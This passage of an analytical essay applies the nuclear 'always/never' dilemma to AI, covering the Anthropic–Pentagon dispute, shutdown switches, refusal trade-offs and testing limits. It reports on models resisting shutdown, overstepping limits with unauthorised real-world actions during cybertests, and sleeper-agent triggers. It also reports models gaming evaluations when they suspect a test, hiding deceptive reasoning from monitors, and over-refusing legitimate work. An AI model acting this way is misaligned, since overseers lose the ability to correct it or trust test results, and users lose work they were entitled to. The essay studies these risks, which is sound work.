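The always and never demands may conflict during training. Withers and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* describes how a model that researchers trained to write buggy code took on a generally malicious persona. The article suggests that training an amoral military version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could have a similar effect. Pursuing the always demand would then undermine the never demand, much as predelegation does. This extrapolation is plausible, but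 writing buggy code is very different from military deception.

Researchers found that when they told models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the models did not go on to misbehave more generally. If this carries over to military work, clear authorisation might limit a model's deception to the tasks it was authorised for. The model would still have to recognise genuine authorisation, however, and an enemy who could forge it would gain control of a model that is good at deceiving people.

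Withers and colleagues also describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations. A military model that deceived only after receiving an authorisation code would work in much the same way, with the code as its permissive action link. But nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to be sure it has no other triggers, whereas an inspector can take a mechanical lock apart.

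*Off Target* is most useful for distinguishing misalignment from ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British aircraft and an American one. The same system had failed to fire when it should have and fired when it shouldn't have. Better engineering could in principle reduce both kinds of error.

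Greater capability can make a misaligned system worse. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. A faster agent would have reached the wrong place sooner. Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem, because the agent gets the coin whenever the test resembles the training.

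Withers and colleagues also warn that one kind of safety measure could create a problem resembling Feaver's paradox of control. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes spot an intention to deceive in it. If government buyers reject any model whose reasoning shows such an intention, developers may train the models not to write it down. The buyers would then see fewer signs of deception but know less about what the model was doing, much as a headquarters may not know that its crews have found a way around a rule.

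### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A conflict of this sort reached the courts in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, takes its chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in department systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

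Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump also accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

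According to The Nation (2026), senior Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using AI for domestic surveillance and would always keep unmanned weapons under human oversight, but they objected to a private company imposing these limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also asked Amodei whether Anthropic would oppose the use of Claude in nuclear operations, such as helping to shoot down enemy missiles in a nuclear war. Amodei reportedly said it would not.

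The federal appeals court in Washington made the clearest argument for "always" when it upheld Hegseth's decision 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Secretary had raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

That is a serious worry about AI, but it doesn't apply well to the disputed contract terms. A trained refusal can make software stop in the middle of a mission, for instance if a model mistakes a lawful order for a prohibited one, but a contract clause doesn't. Commanders can't easily plan around unpredictable refusals. Deleting the clause would leave those refusals in the model, and training them away could change its behaviour in other situations.

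A refusal isn't always a failure. Scharre's 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts an American air strike on a suspected Serbian radar in April 1999. A weapons officer was steering the weapon remotely through a camera in its nose. Seconds before impact, the crew saw what looked like a church steeple, and the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The weapon missed its assigned target, but few commanders would call that a failure of "always". Anyone who demands that an AI always obey has to decide whether that means obeying the words of an order or its purpose.

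Anthropic's position only partly matches Feaver's "never", which prohibits use without proper authority. Its point about reliability fits, since an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong people has done something nobody authorised. But Anthropic's terms would also have restricted uses that the government had properly authorised, as if a bomb manufacturer had kept one of the launch codes. The dispute is therefore partly about civilian control, the third demand in Feaver and Geers's trilemma, though that demand usually concerns generals rather than a company.

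*When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, observes that the Pentagon spoke of command, law and sovereignty while Anthropic spoke of alignment and technical uncertainty, and that each took the other's vocabulary as a sign of bad faith. The "always/never" framing might have helped, because it treats both demands as legitimate, but it wouldn't have settled who decides how to balance them.

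The courts haven't settled that either. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. In October, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that the company had asked for the rehearing after losing in Washington. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

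### The case against nuclear comparisons

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a roundtable in Washington, where more than 60 specialists discussed what people working on AI could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation published a summary in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The phrase "always/never" appears in neither the summary nor the background paper by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

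Participants found the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI informative but incomplete. Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. The risks of AI are also more uncertain than the effects of a nuclear explosion, and they are spread across civilian and military life. Several participants also objected to treating AI as a single thing, since software that schedules repairs poses quite different problems from software that recommends targets.

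Panda adds that computing has no equivalent of fissile material. Inspectors can say roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI is much harder to estimate because data, training methods and design also count. He thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could spread gradually, like electricity. He draws partly on a 2025 essay by Iskander Rehman that discusses nuclear analogies for AI at greater length.

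These are good objections to copying the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but several matter much less for always/never, which concerns how a government controls weapons it already has. For example, the difficulty of counting dangerous computers has little to do with whether a given model obeys an order. The objections about ownership and treating AI as one thing do matter, because Feaver's dilemma depends on a recognised authority and a definite act, the use of a nuclear weapon.

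Panda also defends part of the comparison. He points out that misperception, poor communication and bad incentives drove some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, and that technical safeguards alone won't fix such problems in AI. He recommends procedures for checking the reliability of people who operate powerful AI, modelled on those for nuclear personnel. Neither lesson depends on AI physically resembling a bomb. The roundtable advised specifying the system, its function and the human role before judging the risk. A designer who does that can also say what "always" and "never" would mean in that case.

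The summary's discussion of speed comes close to Feaver's dilemma. One panelist argued that responding slowly to a nuclear crisis can help to calm it, which the summary contrasts with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. The summary also recommends that agencies require new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool takes on riskier decisions, which would mean revisiting the balance between "always" and "never". Participants also wanted AI companies to set voluntary red lines against giving AI nuclear launch authority. These would be much narrower than Anthropic's terms, but both depend on the idea that a supplier may limit what its customer does.

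| Text | Both demands? | Conflict between them? | Reason for "always"? | Who orders, who might disobey? | Continual adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre's interview, on nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, deterrence | The president; rogue actors | Not in that passage |
| January 2026 strategy, sentence on alignment | As speed and alignment | Yes | Only that slowness is risky | No | No |
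| *Off Target* | Yes | Yes, through training | Yes, military advantage | Authorised users; the model | Partly, as capabilities grow |
| The department's case against Anthropic | Mostly "always" | Yes | Yes, failed operations | The government; the company and its model | No |
| Anthropic's case | Mostly "never" | No | No | Disputed | Partly, since AI is "not yet" reliable |
| Roundtable summary | Partly | Yes, as speed against restraint | Briefly, as assured retaliation | Human decision-makers; disobedience missing | Yes, by fresh review |

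### If the AI is the weapon

The simplest way to apply the dilemma to advanced AI is to substitute the AI for the bomb. The AI must then always act when a proper authority tells it to and never act otherwise.

The always/never dilemma applies well to autonomous weapons. Scharre's 2016 report compares two hypothetical drones that hunt enemy radars. One must radio a person for approval before each attack, while the other attacks without approval. If the enemy jams the radio, only the second can still attack. But if the targeting software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, a person can stop the first drone after a single bad request, whereas the second may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Like a permissive action link, the approval requirement helps prevent attacks that should not happen ("never") but makes the weapon less likely to work when it is needed ("always").

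The Patriot accidents of 2003 show how easily an operator can undo a safeguard against automatic firing. After the first one, the Army kept its batteries on standby. Nine days later, a battery reported an incoming missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. To defend against it, the operator brought the battery to "ready", without realising or remembering that it was in automatic mode. The battery fired a missile that hit an American fighter and killed the pilot.

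The reason for "always" is harder to apply outside nuclear forces. Nuclear forces need "always" for deterrence, so too much safety can make nuclear war more likely. If a drone fails to attack, a battle may be lost or soldiers may die. Those are good reasons to want the drone to work, but its failure doesn't usually make a runaway drone more likely.

Competition between states is the closest substitute for deterrence. In the interview, Scharre quotes the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made bad decisions faster. A cautious country might then lose to a reckless one, whose AI would be more dangerous to everybody. This resembles the argument from deterrence, because too much caution increases the danger it was supposed to reduce. But it supports having good AI soon, which doesn't require every model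 to obey every lawful order. It also assumes that the reckless country's AI would work well enough to win.

Conventional deterrence could be another reason for "always", since an enemy might attack if it believed that the defender's fleet of drones would refuse to fight or could be jammed. That depends on how much the defender relies on the drones. Deterrence gives no reason for "always" in a civilian chatbot, where a wrongful refusal is mostly an inconvenience, though it could be much worse for someone asking about an overdose.

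AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how often people use it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help plan operations. A system in constant use will fail regularly even if its failure rate is very low. If people sent a model a million forbidden requests a day and it wrongly obeyed one in a million, it would fail about once a day.

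The Patriot accidents illustrate the same problem. They made up two of the system's eleven engagements during the invasion, or 18 percent, which the Army's investigators considered unacceptable. But with 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, there were perhaps millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat. The failure rate was high per engagement but very low per aircraft observed, so anyone setting a "never" standard has to specify which rate it limits. Constant use does let developers measure common failures, which they would have to guess at in the nuclear case.

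Copies of the same software are likely to share any flaw. Suppose that each of 1,000 drones has a one in a thousand chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, for an average of one mistake a day. If the mistakes are independent, seven or more will occur on only about one day in 12,000. If they all come from one shared flaw, there will be no mistakes on most days, but about once in three years all 1,000 drones will attack wrong targets together. Scharre argues that human variety protects against this, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

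There is a strong objection to comparing AI with a warhead, which is that a warhead has no aims. It can't learn the wrong objective or behave better because it has detected a test. But Feaver's theory also covers people, whom he ranked above hardware, and people have aims, misunderstand orders and sometimes disobey. A misaligned model resembles an unreliable officer more than a faulty bomb. Withers and colleagues make the same comparison when they write that national security work will require of AI what it requires of human operators. The comparison is imperfect because an army can't make 10,000 copies of an officer, and screening methods that work on people may not work on a model.

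### If the shutdown mechanism is the weapon

The dilemma can apply to an AI's off switch as well as to the switches that Hays recommends for nuclear command. The off switch must always work when a proper authority orders a shutdown, and never by accident or for anyone else.

The case for "always" is much stronger here, because a shutdown may be the last protection against a system that has started to pursue the wrong objective. Withers and colleagues are particularly concerned about a model that copies itself to outside computers, because its operators would then lose most of their power to change it or turn it off. Operators who doubted that their off switch would work would also have reason to shut the system down at the first ambiguous sign, much as a government that doubts its command system may feel pressure to launch early.

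An incident in Scharre's report shows the reason for "never" just as clearly. When eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The appeals court was worried about this kind of unintended shutdown.

Turning a system off doesn't always make it safe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the automatic shutdown stopped the chain reaction, but the core still produced heat and needed cooling. Another safety device, a pressure-release valve, opened correctly and then failed to close, so a third of the water in the core escaped. An AI that controls a power grid or a formation of aircraft would also need a safe way to hand over its work, and that handover could fail.

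How readily a switch should trigger depends on the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is really misbehaving, *C* the cost of stopping it needlessly and *L* the loss from letting it continue if it is misbehaving. Stopping it is better on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If letting a misbehaving AI run would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the operators should stop the AI once the probability that it is misbehaving exceeds about 0.1 percent. If the AI is guiding missile defences during an attack, an unnecessary stop might do as much harm as failing to stop a misbehaving AI, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. The same switch may therefore need different settings in peace and war. Steinbruner described this shift, from negative towards positive control, for nuclear forces on alert.

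Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that trip easily. American regulators introduced them after automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in 2010, and they halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average day and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Exchanges can tolerate these halts because trading resumes afterwards and a regulator can make everyone stop together. In war, nobody can make both sides stop, so a country that turns off its own AI may be the only one to do so.

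This version of the comparison is also limited because a nuclear missile doesn't resist being launched, whereas Withers and colleagues cite tests in which AI models resisted shutdown. More capable models might be better at resisting, so a switch that works on today's models could fail on later ones. Engineers would have to test the switch on each new model, and the test would be of little use if the model behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested.

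Another problem is who controls the off switch. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, but the developer, the customer, a regulator and a court might all claim the right to turn off an AI or keep it running. Each also controls only some of the systems in use. Duffy reports in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that soon after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the deal included all the safety terms that Anthropic had wanted and more. Whether or not it did, Anthropic's refusal didn't decide what the military could do with AI. An off switch has a similar limit, because a company can't use it to stop another company's model.

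Even so, designers can use the formula to calculate the benefit of meeting Lin's condition that the rest of the system can work without the AI. Suppose that *C* equals *L*, and a backup for the missile defences cuts *C* to a tenth of *L*. The threshold for stopping the AI then falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, so operators can act on much weaker evidence of misbehaviour. The backup has to run on different software, because otherwise it may have the same flaw that made the shutdown necessary.

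## Experiments and tests that bear on the trade-off

Operators need some idea of how often an AI misbehaves to choose a sensible threshold for shutting it down. Nuclear planners face a similar problem in balancing "always" against "never", because nobody can run a nuclear crisis a thousand times and count the failures. Researchers have used substitutes, such as surveys about hypothetical crises and tests of AI models unrelated to nuclear weapons.

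### Automated nuclear threats

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues suggested that a state might threaten to automate its launches to gain leverage over an enemy. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested whether such a threat would work. Its reasoning comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling and the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because it would follow its program even if a sane leader would back down.

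Three survey experiments in Britain included 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which Putin says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of either. About half of the public respondents read that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically, while the rest read that Putin would make the decision. The MPs read both the automated and the human-controlled versions, in random order.

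The table shows how the answers changed when a computer controlled the launch instead of Putin.

| Group | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public sample | Up 12 points | Up 13 points | Lower |
| Second public sample | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| MPs | Up 0.6 points, not significant | Up 1.6 points, not significant | Down about 9 points |

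In the first public sample, automation made the threat more believable and increased the fear of an accident by about the same amount, which is the always/never trade-off as an adversary might perceive it. The wording probably contributed to both effects, since people were told explicitly that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. But automation still raised both estimates in the second survey, which dropped that phrase.

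The MPs' answers matter more because MPs are closer to the people a real threat would have to frighten. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether a human or a computer controlled the launch, but they were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The experiment didn't test either explanation. With only 117 respondents, it could also have missed a modest effect on credibility or on the fear of accidents.

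Credibility is a reasonable stand-in for part of "always", because Feaver's case for "always" depends on what a rival's planners believe. But Feaver was concerned with retaliation after an attack, while Putin's threat in the survey is meant to protect an invasion. The respondents also weren't judging whether Russia's weapons would still work after a first strike. Their answers can't be used to estimate an automated system's real accident rate, which would depend on its engineering.

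The experiment complicates Feaver's account, which treats a higher risk of accidents only as a disadvantage for the country that owns the weapons. In a game of chicken, the owner may want the other side to fear an accident, because that fear is another reason to back down. A government that wanted to coerce its neighbours might therefore advertise a weakness in its "never" safeguards instead of fixing it. The weakness would still endanger that government, since a mistaken launch could bring retaliation.

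### What language models advise in a nuclear crisis

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested eight American and Chinese models. They used 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. About half described a crisis, and the others concerned arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences about the stakes. They put each prompt to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

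In the crisis scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options' combined share of answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

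The models were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Part of this comes from the team's use of a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. An operator could ask five times and take the most common answer, much as a two-of-three lock tolerates one faulty part. That might help with DeepSeek, since 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. But voting makes advice more consistent without making it better. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also chose nuclear use most often.

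The advice also depended on which country was seeking it. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The models may have picked up a prejudice in training, or they may have been reflecting real differences in nuclear policy. Some answers for China, for example, mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

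None of these percentages is a failure rate, because the scenarios have no correct answers and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. The models were asked for advice, with a nuclear threat as one option, and were given no orders, so they could not violate "never" by recommending the threat or "always" by recommending restraint. To measure the dilemma itself, researchers would have to give a model a mixture of genuine and forged orders, then count the genuine ones it rejected and the forged ones it accepted.

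The benchmark is also weak evidence about any system a government might use. Real advisers can ask for more information, consult allies or attach conditions, none of which the multiple-choice format allows. When the team reran a sample of the crisis prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine several of the listed options. A deployed system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs separate testing. The results are best read as a warning against trusting a single chatbot answer about a nuclear crisis.

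### Refusing too much and helping too much

Developers of general-purpose AI measure two opposite errors in the same model, refusing a legitimate request and helping with a harmful one. If the AI takes the place of the weapon in Feaver's dilemma, the first error is a failure of "always" and the second is a failure of "never".

A simple model with invented numbers helps interpret the results. Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold *t*. Legitimate requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score *d*, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of legitimate requests and lets through a share Φ(*t* − *d*) of harmful ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A better filter separates the two kinds of request more clearly, so its *d* is larger.

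| Filter | Threshold | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, *d* = 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Older, stricter setting | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Newer, *d* = 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Newer, looser setting | 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Changing the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, while improving the filter can reduce both. The last row shows the risk of judging progress by one error alone. The newer filter is better, but its operators have set it so loosely that it lets through more than twice as many harmful requests as the older one did at its balanced setting.

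Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 partly resemble those of a model set to refuse less readily. The *System Card* (2026) reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but responded safely to harmful ones slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly when the requests concerned illegal drugs. The pattern was clearer when the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and with work that could serve good or bad ends, and it refused malicious requests least often. These rankings fit the trade-off well, but they don't show whether the model had also become better at telling legitimate requests from malicious ones.

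In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 got better at handling requests about biological weapons but worse at handling those about surveillance and influence operations, a difference that a single score for "never" would have hidden.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives better evidence that a developer can reduce one error without a matching increase in the other. Anthropic designed the model's cybersecurity filters to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, and they wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. But they were still more likely to trigger than the filters on Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and it accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. As the damage from a wrong answer grows, a developer has reason to tolerate more wrong refusals, so users may not find the filters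 less strict even as they improve.

Anthropic also avoided part of the trade-off by releasing the same model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 had looser restrictions and was open only to vetted people and organisations. This works a little like a permissive action link, because a security researcher with the right credentials gets an answer that a stranger doesn't. If the vetting is reliable, the company can reduce wrongful refusals for vetted users without loosening restrictions for everyone else.

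The developer ran all of these tests on its own products, so they are weaker evidence than an outside comparison would be. Still, the company had little to gain from reporting that its new model refused malicious requests least often. These results suggest that newer models have not improved steadily on both errors. Better filters can ease the trade-off, and the developer then decides how much of the gain to use for helpfulness and how much for safety.

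### Why testing can't easily establish "never"

A run of successful tests shows only that failures are probably rare. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. It takes about 3 million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million. Confirming the Walske limit of one in a billion for a warhead in normal conditions with the same confidence would take about 3 billion.

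Weapons engineers can avoid most of that work by combining barriers. About 3,000 tests without a failure would show that one barrier fails less than once in a thousand times. If a second barrier does equally well and the two fail independently, both will fail less than once in a million times. As with the locks, this calculation assumes that the barriers share no weakness. Engineers can support that assumption by using parts that work on different physical principles.

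Nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts like these. A developer can put a separate monitor around the model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that typically one advanced AI checks another's actions and written reasoning. But two models with similar training may make similar mistakes. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than expected.

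Even a measured failure rate can mislead, because it depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This alarming figure comes from a single kind of task, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

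Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that this search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which lowers the rate to one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access. Adding millions of cases in which a model could hardly have done this kind of harm lowers the rate without making the model safer. The failure rate in the Patriot missile accidents also depended on what was counted, since it was high per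 engagement and very low per aircraft.

### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Unlike a warhead, an AI model might work out that it is being tested, and newer models often consider the possibility. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

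In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when it did not suspect it was being tested. If it suspected a test 96 percent of the time, only 40,000 of a million clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The tests would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 13,000, instead of one in 330,000. If the model suspected a test every time, it could pass any number of tests and still misbehave in real use.

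Nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. A better measure is how often the suspicion affects a decision, which Anthropic has tried to estimate by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This criticism is fair because a safety guarantee depends on the direction and size of the effect, and readers need both to know how far to discount a good result.

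A model's false belief that nothing is real could also make it more dangerous in actual use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Because of this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

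Nuclear forces have a milder version of this problem with people. An officer who turns a key in a simulator presumably knows that no missile will fly, so a perfect record in exercises is limited evidence of how the officer would respond to a real order. That uncertainty mostly affects "always", whereas "never" is the bigger concern for AI models.

### Risk in words and in numbers

Developers don't put a figure like Walske's on the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses the likelihood of its main claims in words. For instance, it calls severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely". Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An argument based on what a model can't do no longer holds when a later model can do it. Among the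 limitations the report lists are that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. After the security incidents, the company raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". This was an honest response to bad news, but outsiders can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

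METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reasoning won't hold for a later model that has the abilities these models lacked. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

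More access would help outside reviewers, but the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

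The AISI result of 9 failures in 43 runs can't be meaningfully compared with Walske's limit of one in a billion. Walske's limit concerns a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, while the AISI figure counts unsanctioned actions of varying seriousness in one exercise. The 96 percent figure doesn't count failures. The Walske criteria also don't cover an officer who uses a weapon without permission, the closest nuclear counterpart to a misaligned model.
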